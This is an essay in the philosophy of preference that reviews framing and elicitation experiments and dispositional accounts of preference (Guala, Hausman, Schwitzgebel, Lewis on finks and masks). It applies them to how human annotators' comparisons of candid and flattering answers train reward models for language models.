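# Preferences as dispositions: what framing and elicitation effects show, and what a reward model would have to track

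## Framing effects, elicitation effects and the question they raise

A preference is a comparative attitude. Someone who prefers tea to coffee ranks tea above coffee, and this ranking, together with a belief about which cup holds which drink, guides which cup they pick up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as an agent's evaluations of one item compared with another. This distinguishes them from impersonal claims that one thing is better than another, and from notions such as "good", which apply to a single item. Economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour. Some philosophers hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that it satisfies their preferences, or a suitably refined set of them.

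All of this works best if people already have their preferences when they come to choose. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have reported two kinds of results that fit badly with that idea. In a framing effect, describing the same options differently changes which one people choose. In an elicitation effect, the preference people express depends on how they are asked. For example, they may favour one option when choosing between two, but put a higher price on the other.

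Each effect violates a requirement that theories of rational choice usually leave unstated. Description invariance requires that a person rank the same options the same way however they are described. Procedure invariance requires that the ranking stay the same whether the person reveals it by choosing, by pricing or in some other way. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, call a violation of either requirement a framing effect. Using "framing" only for descriptions and "elicitation" for methods of asking makes it easier to see what an experimenter has changed.

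Saying that two descriptions present "the same options" requires a standard of sameness. Tversky and Kahneman gave one in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). If a decision maker would, on reflection, regard two descriptions as describing the same problem, both should lead to the same choice, even when the decision maker does not stop to reflect. The standard is the decision maker's own reflective judgment, so an experimenter's opinion that two wordings are equivalent is not enough to show that they are.

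### The disease problem

The best-known framing effect comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia answered a questionnaire in class about a hypothetical disease outbreak in the United States that was expected to kill 600 people. They chose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

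If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. Both programmes have an expected 200 survivors, and a person may reasonably prefer either the certain outcome or the gamble. Description invariance requires only that this preference not depend on whether the outcomes are described in terms of how many people are "saved" or how many "die".

Each respondent saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, the percentages imply that at least half of such people would accept the sure programme under one wording and reject it under the other. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In a study of lung cancer treatments, some respondents read how many patients out of 100 were alive at each stage after surgery or radiation therapy, and others read how many had died. Radiation was favoured by 18% of those given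 the survival figures and 44% of those given the mortality figures. According to Tversky and Kahneman, the shift was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients.

The disease problem has replicated well, though with a smaller effect. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues gave it to 6,271 people in 36 samples, 25 from the United States and 11 from elsewhere. The combined effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.60 (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67), compared with 1.13 in the original study. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. It did not differ detectably between laboratory and online participants, or between samples from the United States and elsewhere.

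The psychologist David Mandel suggested that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200". If so, the two versions describe different programmes, and responding to them differently does not violate description invariance. In *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with wording that ruled out this reading and still found the effect.

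Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports a version of the problem that did not produce a statistically significant effect. In the autumn of 2020, 1,000 Americans answered a question about rules on reopening their own state during COVID-19 instead of one about an imaginary outbreak, and the gap between the two wordings shrank to about 5 percentage points. Framing still seems to matter when the stakes feel real, since most of the eleven other estimates Gaines collected from studies run in 2020 were at least as large as the effect in the 36-sample replication, though none was as large as the original. If anything, respondents who knew somebody who had died of the disease were closer to the 1981 pattern than the rest, but they were too few for a firm result. The safest summary is that the effect is real, smaller than the first experiment suggested,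 and not guaranteed to appear in every version of the problem.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A decade before the disease problem, Lichtenstein and Slovic's (1971) *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* reported an elicitation effect that is in some ways more awkward, because it shows up within one person. The study used pairs of bets with nearly equal expected value, the average a bet would pay over many plays. In each pair, the safer bet gave a high chance of a modest win, for example a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. The big-prize bet gave a smaller chance of a much bigger win, for example a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. These two examples are worth $3.95 and $3.94 on average.

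In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose which bet they would rather play from each of a series of pairs. Each pair had a safer bet and a bet with a bigger prize. After about an hour of other work, the students saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If choices and prices express the same ranking, people should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the big-prize bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal, choosing the big-prize bet but putting the higher price on the safer one, was rare, and 144 students never made it.

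Indifference does not explain these reversals. The students had rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"), and the average rating was as high where they later reversed as where they stayed consistent. Carelessness does not explain the reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic modeled what would happen if each student had one true ranking and sometimes made mistakes in reporting it. The model predicted that reversals in the two directions would be about equally common, but one direction was far more common.

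In the second experiment, participants named the highest price they would pay for a bet instead of the lowest they would accept for it. This lowered the prices of the big-prize bets and reduced the number of reversals. In the third, participants played for money. The table shows the share of choices that the later prices contradicted, calculated from the proportions in the 1971 article.

| Experiment | People | Price | Payoff | Safer bet chosen, other bet priced higher | Big-prize bet chosen, other bet priced higher |
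|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | selling | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | buying | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | selling | real | 56% | 11% |

The third experiment was very small, with 14 students, but carefully designed. Each student made every choice and named every price three times. The experimenters reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round, and only that round counted. A roulette wheel then generated an offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the student's price, the student sold the bet for that offer; otherwise the student played it. Students could gain nothing by naming a price other than what the bet was worth to them, and the experimenters explained this to them. Even so, 11 of the 14 reversed at least once.

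In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen the safer bet on all three occasions. He had also priced it at 400 points each time, and had priced the big-prize bet at 500, 650 and 550. An experimenter could exploit these answers by selling him the big-prize bet for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safer bet, which he would rather play, and buying that back for 400. The experimenter would gain 150 points and could then start again. The experimenters pointed out the inconsistency to the eleven students who had reversed. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing about this "money pump". The other two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected how they really felt about the bets.

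Casino customers did the same when Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment in Las Vegas for *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Reversals also occur outside gambling. Gold and List describe a later experiment on two candidates for an engineering job, one with better technical knowledge and the other better with people. When participants chose between them, 65% picked the stronger engineer. Other participants had one score missing and filled in the number that would make the candidates equally suitable. Judging by their answers, only 34% would have ranked the stronger engineer first. Framing effects also occur without risk. People judge the quality of beef differently when they read that it is 75% lean than when they read that it is 25% fat.

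### What a changed choice leaves open

On the usual meaning of "prefers", nobody can strictly prefer A to B and B to A at once. So the student's choices and prices in the transcript cannot both match a single ranking of the two bets. This raises the question of what he preferred before anybody asked him.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. Under this definition the puzzle mostly disappears, because a different choice is a different preference. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a preference is instead an attitude that guides choice, a changed choice might mean that the attitude changed, that something interfered with it, or that there was no attitude to begin with.

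Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape. Which of two neighbouring mountains looks taller may depend on where an observer stands, but a good observer's judgment of which is taller should not change with position. The comparison fits description invariance, but it assumes that the mountains have heights a surveyor could measure. Framing and elicitation effects cast doubt on whether people's preferences have anything that corresponds to those heights.

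### From human comparisons to a reward model

The same doubt arises whenever someone collects choices to learn what people prefer, and AI developers now depend on doing so. A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, can produce many different answers to one request. Developers steer it towards answers that people like using reinforcement learning from human feedback, whose standard form Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) lay out in *Position*. Human annotators read two answers to the same request and mark the one they favour. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which takes in a request and an answer and returns a number, so that the favoured answer tends to get the higher number. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. At that stage the score stands in for the annotators, who will never see most of the answers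 it applies to.

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes that the annotator has a preference between the answers and that the task captures it. They think this assumption is reasonable when one answer is clearly better, but much less so when annotators judge qualities such as harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support.

The question matters because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. If the comparisons reflect rankings that annotators already held, the new scores can be right or wrong about those rankings. If a phrase in the instructions determined the results, the reward model may learn to predict the influence of that phrase, and the developer will then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

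Suppose a user sends an assistant a short story and asks for an opinion. A candid answer is that the opening works, but the middle drags and the ending depends on a coincidence. A flattering answer is that the story is a delight and ready for a publisher. The developer asks an annotator which answer is more useful to the writer, and the annotator picks the candid one. Some weeks later, the developer revises the instructions and asks which of the same two answers the annotator would rather the writer received. This time the annotator picks the flattering one. The developer meant the two questions as two ways of asking for the same judgment, and the annotator, on reading them together, would agree that they are. Since the answers themselves have not changed, this is an elicitation effect. No single pair of scores can fit both of the developer's records, because each answer would have to score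 higher than the other.

Perhaps the annotator had no preference between these answers before being asked, and each wording of the question then led to a different judgment.

Or perhaps the annotator preferred the candid answer all along, and the second wording brought in something, such as a reluctance to discourage a beginner, that kept this preference from showing without removing it. (The hidden preference could just as well be for the flattering answer, with the first wording doing the hiding.)

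Alternatively, the preference itself may depend on context. The annotator would then be stably disposed to favour candour when asked about usefulness and flattery when asked what the writer should receive, and would give the same answers a month later.

The two marks are compatible with all of these readings, but how the developer should treat them depends on which reading is true. If the annotator has no preference, there is nothing in the annotator for the score to match. If the annotator has a hidden preference, one mark is right and the other is misleading. If the preference depends on context, both marks are right, provided the developer has recorded which wording produced each one.

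## What it means to say that a preference is a disposition

Salt is soluble even in a dry jar, because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. Solubility is a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way under certain conditions. Water is the trigger, dissolving is the manifestation, and the crystal structure that makes the salt dissolve in water is the causal basis. If a preference is also a disposition, the annotator could have preferred the candid answer even during weeks when nobody was asking about it, meaning that the annotator would have favoured that answer in the right circumstances.

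Philosophers who accept this still disagree about what counts as "the right circumstances" and whether the disposition has to be a state of mind.

### Guala's account

Guala (2019), in *Preferences: Neither Behavioural nor Mental*, starts from a stipulated definition. A system has a disposition to do B in circumstances C when its causal properties are such that it does B when C occurs. He writes this as a schema:

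C [+ causal basis] → B

The brackets mark what a claim about a disposition leaves out. Someone can know that a vase is fragile, and so know to handle it with care, without knowing how cracks spread through glass. The schema also leaves some conditions unstated. Petrol burns at high temperatures only if there is oxygen, and perhaps only with high probability, so a disposition can be present without showing itself.

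When the disposition is a preference, the circumstances include the person's beliefs. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio to Pizza Bella Napoli but believes that Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers Bella Napoli, believes that both are open, and goes there too. The two men have opposite preferences, but equating preference with choice would imply that they have the same one.

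If an economist tries to save the equation by adding beliefs to the background conditions, she can infer Tony's preferences from his choices only if she knows what he believes. But she can infer his beliefs from his behaviour only if she already knows his preferences. Guala concludes that nobody can define preferences in terms of behaviour alone. He calls them belief-dependent dispositions, a phrase he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman.

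Two annotators can likewise give identical marks while having opposed preferences. Suppose both mark the candid answer about the short story. One thinks candour is better for the writer. The other would rather the writer received the flattering answer, but believes that the developer drops annotators who reward flattery.

Guala's other main claim is that a preference can stay the same while its causal basis varies. Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, the memory made him feel sick. The second time he did not feel sick, but he remembered the illness and decided against the pizza. By the third time he refused out of habit, without thinking about it. Guala counts all three refusals as showing one preference, although a different process produced each. Philosophers call such a preference multiply realisable.

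The three processes give the same response over a certain range of circumstances, but their responses may differ outside it. If the waiter could prove that the sausage was fresh, Tony the deliberator might order it, while Tony the creature of habit might refuse without listening. Guala allows for this when he says that knowing the causal basis usually helps people describe the disposition correctly.

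The causal basis can also vary between kinds of chooser. Guala compares a person choosing among three cars with a university committee choosing among three job candidates.

| Ranked by | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | Car X | Car Y | Car Z |
| Speed | Car Z | Car X | Car Y |
| Price | Car Y | Car Z | Car X |
| Committee member 1 | Smith | Jones | Brown |
| Committee member 2 | Brown | Smith | Jones |
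| Committee member 3 | Jones | Brown | Smith |

To save effort, a car buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better in more respects. The buyer picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, so the buyer's preferences form a cycle. A committee's rules require it to vote on two candidates at a time, and by two votes to one it picks Smith over Jones, Jones over Brown, and Brown over Smith. The committee's choices form the same kind of cycle, but they result from a voting rule, while the buyer's result from a mental shortcut. The committee therefore needs a different rule, and presenting the options differently will not help it.

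Economists routinely apply the theory of choice to households, and biologists have found orderly preferences in animals. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for example, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. Guala therefore does not treat all preferences as mental states. The explanation for a preference depends on who or what is choosing: "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans".

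### Is this behaviourism again?

Guala acknowledges that dispositional views of preference have traditionally been associated with behaviourists, who also explained mental terms by what people are disposed to do. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing behavioural dispositions. Guala's account differs because it includes beliefs, which nobody can observe directly, among the triggering circumstances, and because it treats preferences as real causes of choice. Whether the difference is deep depends on whether a behaviourist could accept a role for beliefs without giving up the rest of behaviourism.

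Economists developed revealed preference theory from Samuelson's proposal. Some of its supporters claim only that economists should use no evidence except choices. Dietrich and List point out that this claim doesn't rule out mental states, since a theory can be about more than its evidence. Archaeologists, for example, dig up pots to learn how people lived. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) argues against a stronger claim, that a preference is simply a pattern in choices. On that stronger claim, saying that someone prefers X to Y means only that they would choose X in certain circumstances where Y was available.

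*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) argues for the stronger claim by using beliefs only to describe the options. Suppose Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste, thinking it is avocado cream. An economist who records a preference for wasabi will predict his next meal badly. Thoma would have the economist describe the option as Sam saw it, including any feature he believed it had if he would have chosen differently without that feature. She thinks the economist can then treat the preference as a matter of what Sam chooses, without making any claim about his motives. Tony's case is then not a problem, because Vesuvio was never among his options.

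Beck replies that Thoma's rule relies on the information about preferences that she wants to do without. Believing that an option has a certain feature changes what people choose because their preferences are sensitive to that feature, so an economist who selects features by this test is using facts about preferences.

A defender of Thoma could answer that an observer can discover which features matter by varying them and watching what people choose, without asking why they matter. This seems right as a point about method, and Thoma recommends something similar in her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), where she would first describe the options in whatever detail captures the pattern of choices and then ask which mental states best explain it. But the pattern alone gives no reason to expect a person to respond the same way in a case nobody has tried. A causal basis does give such a reason, and on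 Guala's account preferences have one.

Thoma's strongest argument is about how detailed preferences would have to be. In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2020), she describes someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give this person one consistent ranking, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting, and do the same for everything else that might matter. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes toward options described this finely. On the quiet day, the drinker just thinks that she likes coffee, and doesn't think about meetings at all.

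Beck answers that a preference need not be a conscious thought. It could be the whole mechanism that leads the drinker to coffee on one day and tea on the other, including the parts that stay idle until there is a meeting. This fits Guala's schema well, since salt in a dry jar also has an idle mechanism.

### Whether the disposition is a state of mind

Hausman defends a mental account of preferences. He holds that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they rank the options as the person understands them, and total because they take in everything that influences the choice apart from beliefs and constraints. If the annotator enjoys the flattering answer more but marks the candid one out of a sense of duty, the total ranking includes that duty and favours the candid answer. A total ranking doesn't have to be carefully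 considered and can rest on a whim.

Hausman has accepted Guala's criticism that his account of preferences as mental evaluations is not general enough. It limits preferences to beings with suitable minds, whereas committees, other animals and robots can all have belief-dependent dispositions to choose. Hausman now grants that his account covers only human preferences, which he still claims are mental. He argues that a disposition to choose something if one believed it was on offer is already a mental preference, so theorists who define preference by hypothetical choices still define it in mental terms.

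Guala's and Hausman's views are therefore close when applied to a human annotator. Guala agrees that the causal basis is mainly psychological in people, and on his account a person's disposition to choose could be an attitude that ranks one option above another.

Dietrich and List think that preferences as Guala describes them are already mental states. They are functionalists, who hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world for an agent, and preferences direct the agent's actions. They argue that the best current theories of economic decisions include states with these roles, and that scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, as physicists accept electrons. They conclude that economists should accept preferences and beliefs as real mental states, unless they have special reasons to doubt the theories.

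Guala shares their view that one preference can have many different causal bases, but he objects that "mental" has become too broad to be useful. Behavioural economists who call for more attention to the mind want their colleagues to study the psychology of human decisions, and calling a committee's ranking mental doesn't help them do that. No existing science explains the preferences of people, committees and crabs together. The disagreement is partly about a word, but it affects where a researcher would look for an explanation.

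In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke asks what a functionalist hypothesis adds to a plain description of how someone responds. His example is Eve, who likes hearing Aerosmith more than hearing Beyoncé. On a simple functionalist hypothesis, outside circumstances, such as the company she has kept, set the values of certain inner variables, and those values lead to her choices. The variables include her utility for each singer or band, which is a number for how much she values hearing them.

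Clarke argues that the two steps reduce to one. If the two-step hypothesis is true, certain circumstances lead to certain choices, which is only an input–output disposition. The inference also works in reverse. Suppose we know only that certain circumstances lead Eve to choose Aerosmith. Those circumstances can do so only by putting her in some physical state. A theorist can then define "having a utility of 100 for Aerosmith" as being in any of the physical states that arise in circumstances where the hypothesis gives Aerosmith that utility. If the other variables are defined in the same way, the two-step hypothesis is true again, as long as these collections of states count as genuine variables.

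Not every collection of states forms a genuine variable. "Solid, liquid or gas" lists the values of one, but a list whose two entries are "a red solid or a blue liquid" and "a blue solid or a red liquid" does not. Functionalists therefore face a dilemma. If they set a strict standard, for instance that the states behind a variable must all lie in one region of the brain, they make risky claims about the brain, which functionalism was meant to avoid. If they set no standard, their hypotheses add hardly anything to a description of input–output dispositions, and a behaviourist could accept them.

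Clarke suggests that a genuine variable must at least be able to take other values. If Eve's utilities are genuine variables in this sense, then for any ranking, some possible intervention would give her that ranking. The same goes for shoppers and voters. There would have to be an intervention that would make a shopper like 100 apples best, then 2, then 3, then none, then 1, and 99 least of all, and another that would make a voter rank a centrist first, a neo-Nazi second and a social democrat last. Clarke doubts that people's dispositions are that malleable.

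The commitment is weaker than it sounds, because nobody has to know how to carry out the intervention, and it could be as drastic as rewiring the brain. Still, a developer who says that an annotator is disposed to favour candid answers has not yet said how far that disposition could change. On Guala's account the developer doesn't have to, since the account leaves the disposition's causal basis unspecified. But the account may still face part of Clarke's problem, because it includes beliefs among the circumstances, and anyone who defines beliefs by their role will have to say which of those variables are genuine.

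### Desire as a whole profile

In Guala's schema, a preference leads to choice behaviour. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, includes much more. Wanting a daughter to do well at school involves being disposed to encourage her, to leave her alone while she does her homework, to feel pleased when she succeeds and anxious when she slacks, and to make plans that help her and reject plans that would not. Schwitzgebel sorts these dispositions into behavioural, phenomenal (to do with conscious experience, including emotion) and cognitive ones. To have the desire is to match the whole profile closely enough, other things being equal, so a parent who doesn't stop to encourage homework while the house is on fire can still have it.

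He compares desires with personality traits. An extravert is someone who fits a certain pattern well enough, and there is nothing more to being an extravert than that. The brain matters only because it supports the pattern, so an alien with a completely different brain would have the same desire if it fit the same pattern.

The approach also covers comparisons. Schwitzgebel describes a neighbour, Ethan, who owned an expensive new pickup truck but could not afford a four-year university. If Ethan generally acted and reacted as though the truck mattered more, he wanted it more than the education, whether or not he ever asked himself which he preferred.

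Because matching a profile is a matter of degree, some people will be in between. A dieter looks at a chocolate cake, feels the urge to eat it, turns away, and sincerely says that he wants to leave it alone. Schwitzgebel prefers to say that the dieter has a mixture of dispositions that doesn't fully match either desire, rather than two desires in conflict, just as someone can be outgoing in some ways and shy in others.

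The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* made dispositions central to the study of mental states, is usually classed as a behaviourist, including by Dietrich and List. But his examples go beyond outward behaviour. In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Michael Kremer quotes Ryle's description of a vain man, who talks about himself and avoids criticism, but also daydreams about his successes and avoids remembering his failures. Schwitzgebel is sympathetic to this reading, but adds that Ryle played down conscious experience and could have done much more to avoid being taken for a behaviourist.

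The profile view is thus further from behaviourism than Guala's account, and less general as a result. A hiring committee can have a steady disposition to choose Smith over Jones, which is enough for a preference on Guala's account. But the committee presumably cannot be disappointed when Smith turns the job down, so it could match at most part of the profile of wanting her.

### Does a disposition explain anything?

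Molière mocked a doctor who explained why opium puts people to sleep by saying that it has a *virtus dormitiva*, a sleep-inducing power. The explanation "The annotator marked the candid answer because the annotator was disposed to favour candid answers" seems to explain just as little.

Guala accepts that the doctor's answer doesn't help anyone who wants to know how opium works, but dispositions can answer other questions. Tony's preference for Vesuvio explains why he usually eats there, and its strength helps indicate whether he would go elsewhere if his favourite pizza cost five dollars more. His dislike of pepperoni explains three refusals that had no mechanism in common. Such explanations can be wrong. If someone took the same amount of cocaine whatever its price, a preference that weighs costs against benefits would be the wrong explanation of the habit, though Guala notes that even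 addicts are rarely that indifferent to price.

Preferences can explain choices and can also be explained themselves. Guala's example is Prospect Theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people actually choose. In it, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their current situation, and losses weigh more heavily than equal gains. These preferences explain choices in the usual way. Psychology explains why people have them, for instance by describing how people simplify a problem before they evaluate the options.

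Beck's further reply uses Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit's idea of a program explanation. Saying that someone has a certain preference narrows the possible mechanisms behind their choices to those that would produce the choices the preference implies, though it does not identify which mechanism it is. Beck admits that this explains little about a single choice by a single person. It explains more when it covers a large set of choices, because fewer mechanisms could produce them all.

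Supporters of revealed preference theory face a similar complaint, that a pattern of choices cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that the complaint rests on a mistaken view of explanation. On the unificationist view she favours, a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns.

All these replies require a preference to cover more than the choice it is supposed to explain. A developer who infers a preference for candour from one of an annotator's marks, and then uses it to explain that mark, is giving the same kind of empty explanation as Molière's doctor. If the annotator has also favoured candid answers about poems, business plans and school essays, the developer can use that preference to predict the annotator's mark on the next short story, and the prediction could fail.

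### What one mark from the annotator settles

On Guala's account, an annotator's mark for the candid answer is one response in one set of circumstances. It rules out some combinations of preference and belief but is consistent with many others. The annotator may value candour, or may value encouragement but believe that this particular writer is a professional who would find the praise insulting.

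The mark also doesn't show what causes the disposition. The cause could be a considered judgment, an instant dislike of gushing prose, or a habit formed over hundreds of earlier comparisons. All three would produce this mark, but they would produce different marks in other comparisons, such as one where the candid answer was also the gushing one.

The mark also doesn't show how much of the situation is part of the trigger. The developer asked which answer was more useful to the writer. The annotator may be disposed to favour the candid answer however the question is put, or only when it mentions usefulness. Beck points out that someone who observed the coffee drinker only on quiet days could conclude that she always ranks coffee above tea. That would correctly summarise every choice so far, but it would be wrong about the mechanism, which also responds to meetings. A developer who has used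 only one wording has the same problem, and would have to vary the wording and check what the annotator believes to find out more.

On Schwitzgebel's view, we can infer even less from the mark, because marking answers is a small part of the profile. Someone who preferred candour for new writers would also tend to wince at empty praise, feel some satisfaction when a writer used hard advice, and give friends frank comments. Suppose the annotator marks the candid answer every time, under every wording, but feels relieved on hearing that the writer received the flattering one. Guala could say that this annotator prefers the candid answer, because the disposition to choose it is steady. Schwitzgebel could say that the annotator is in between, like the dieter with the cake. We could not choose between these descriptions by collecting more marks, because an annotator who felt no such relief could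 have left the same ones.

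## How a disposition can be present without showing

Guala allows that a disposition can be present without showing, as petrol is still flammable when there is no oxygen, but he doesn't say what limits this. Without a limit, a theorist could credit an annotator with any preference and explain away every mark that conflicted with it. The natural way to set a limit is to say what the annotator would do if asked.

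### The simple conditional analysis

On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to give response R to trigger T if and only if it would give R if T occurred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among the analysis's supporters. Rudolf Carnap had earlier proposed that an object placed in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, which doesn't settle whether salt that is never placed in water is soluble. The simple conditional analysis counts that salt as soluble because it would dissolve if placed in water.

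Applied to the short story, the analysis implies that the annotator prefers the candid answer if and only if the annotator would mark it in answer to the developer's question. By definition, an annotator who would mark the flattering answer does not prefer the candid one. The analysis therefore rules out any preference that fails to show when its trigger occurs. Three kinds of counterexample suggest that the analysis is wrong.

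### Finks

In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin described a device called an electro-fink. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. When connected to a dead wire, the electro-fink detects an approaching conductor and makes the wire live at that moment. The wire would conduct if touched, so the simple analysis counts it as live even while it is dead. The device can also do the opposite, making a live wire dead whenever a conductor comes near, so that the wire is live but wouldn't conduct if touched.

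A question can act on a preference in the same way. Suppose the developer's question comes with a note explaining that useful feedback tells a writer what to change. The idea is new to the annotator, who accepts it and from then on favours the candid answer. A week earlier, the annotator would have marked the candid answer if asked this question, but didn't yet prefer it, because the question created the preference. A question can also remove a preference, for instance by asking for written reasons first, if the annotator finds none of them convincing.

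One objection to Martin concerns timing. If the device takes a moment to make a live wire dead, some current flows first, so the wire does conduct. If it takes no time, the example requires a strange instantaneous causation, and our intuitions about it may be unreliable. David Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, replies that many responses take time to complete. If the response is a current that lasts long enough to electrocute somebody, a fast circuit-breaker can serve as the fink. This reply applies well to preferences, since reading and comparing two answers takes a minute or more, and an attitude can come or go in that time.

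### Masks

Mark Johnston (1992) and Alexander Bird (1998) described another kind of interference. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if someone struck it. The packing leaves the glass as fragile as before but blocks the process by which the blow would break it. Johnston called such a factor a mask. Bird called it an antidote, since a poison remains disposed to kill even when an antidote saves the person who swallowed it. *Teleological Dispositions* points out that even a poison that is already killing someone need not kill them, since an antidote may still arrive.

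Haste can mask a preference. If the annotator has two minutes, they notice that the flattering answer contains nothing useful to the writer, and they pick the candid one. With only twenty seconds, they skim both and pick the flattering one for its warm opening, even though they still care about the same things. Politeness can also mask a preference, as when the annotator thinks the candid answer is better but can't bring themselves to send it to a beginner.

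The most important distinction for anyone collecting preferences is whether a circumstance blocked a preference or the question created one. If haste masked an annotator's preference for candour, the hurried mark misrepresents the annotator. If the note about useful feedback created the preference, the annotator had no earlier preference for the mark to represent, and a note about encouragement might have created the opposite preference without misrepresenting anything.

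An antidote would be a fink if it destroyed a poison in the stomach, and a mask if it kept the body from absorbing the poison. Likewise, a reminder that the writer is a beginner might persuade the annotator that encouragement is better, or it might leave the annotator's view unchanged but make them too embarrassed to act on it. The developer can't tell which happened from the wording of the reminder.

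### Mimics

A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck. In a story that Lewis credits to Daniel Nolan, the Hater of Styrofoam hears this sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, so the simple analysis counts it as disposed to break.

An annotator with no preference between the two answers might ask a colleague who loves candour and copy the colleague's choice, or might click whichever answer is on the left, which happens to be the candid one. Either way, the annotator marks the candid answer without coming to prefer it.

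Lewis thinks that some dispositional words require the response to come about in a standard way and others don't. "Fragile" requires this, or at least suggests it. "Lethal virus" does not, since HIV is lethal even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections. "Preference" seems closer to "fragile" here. A mark manifests a preference only if the preference helped to produce it. The requirement can't be too narrow, though, because Guala counted Tony's nausea, his deliberation and his habit as three routes from one preference. A habit of picking candid answers might be such a route, unlike a habit of clicking on the left.

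The table shows what each factor could do to the annotator's preference for the candid answer.

| Factor | Before the question | While answering | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fink that creates the preference | absent | present | candid |
| Fink that removes the preference | present | absent | either |
| Mask | present | present | flattering |
| Mimic | absent | absent | candid |

### Lewis's repair

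Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis by rejecting the usual verdicts on these cases. They say that the packed glass isn't disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing, and that it would break if struck that way. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that this defence fails.

Lewis had already given a reason to resist such a defence. He imagines a sorcerer who likes one fragile glass and is ready to cast a spell that would toughen it as soon as anything struck it. Until then the sorcerer leaves the glass alone, and it remains an exact duplicate of other glasses from the same production line. Those glasses are fragile, so Lewis concludes that this one is too. He holds that dispositions are intrinsic, meaning they depend on what a thing is like in itself and on the laws of nature, not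 on what is nearby.

David Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling with a very big brother. Anyone who bullies Willie will regret it because the brother will retaliate, so Lewis attributes the disposition to the brother. In the same way, if an annotator's marks favour candour only because they are copied from a colleague, the disposition to favour candour is the colleague's.

Lewis therefore repairs the analysis by holding the causal basis in place. On his version, a thing is disposed at a given time to give response R to trigger T if and only if

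1. it has some intrinsic property B at that time, and
2. if T occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, T and B would together cause R, and B would be everything that the thing itself had to contribute.

Lewis's analysis handles both of Martin's cases. The live wire has a property that would cause it to conduct if it kept that property, whatever the device would do, and the dead wire does not yet have such a property.

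Lewis's analysis requires B to be the thing's whole contribution to causing the response, so a thing that has only part of what it must contribute doesn't yet have the disposition. Suppose the annotator already values honesty but has no view on whether honesty suits beginners until the developer's instructions supply one. Valuing honesty then helps cause the annotator to favour the candid answer, but it wasn't enough without the new view. On Lewis's analysis, the annotator wasn't disposed to favour that answer before reading the instructions. Theories of constructed preference describe people as often being in roughly this position.

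The case is less clear if the annotator works out the missing view unaided. A struck glass vibrates and develops tiny cracks before it breaks, but these changes don't show that it wasn't fragile before the blow. Similarly, if the question only prompts the annotator to think, and their existing values determine the conclusion, the question seems to trigger a disposition rather than create one, as a fink would. The preference could then be new as a conscious judgment even though the disposition behind it was already there.

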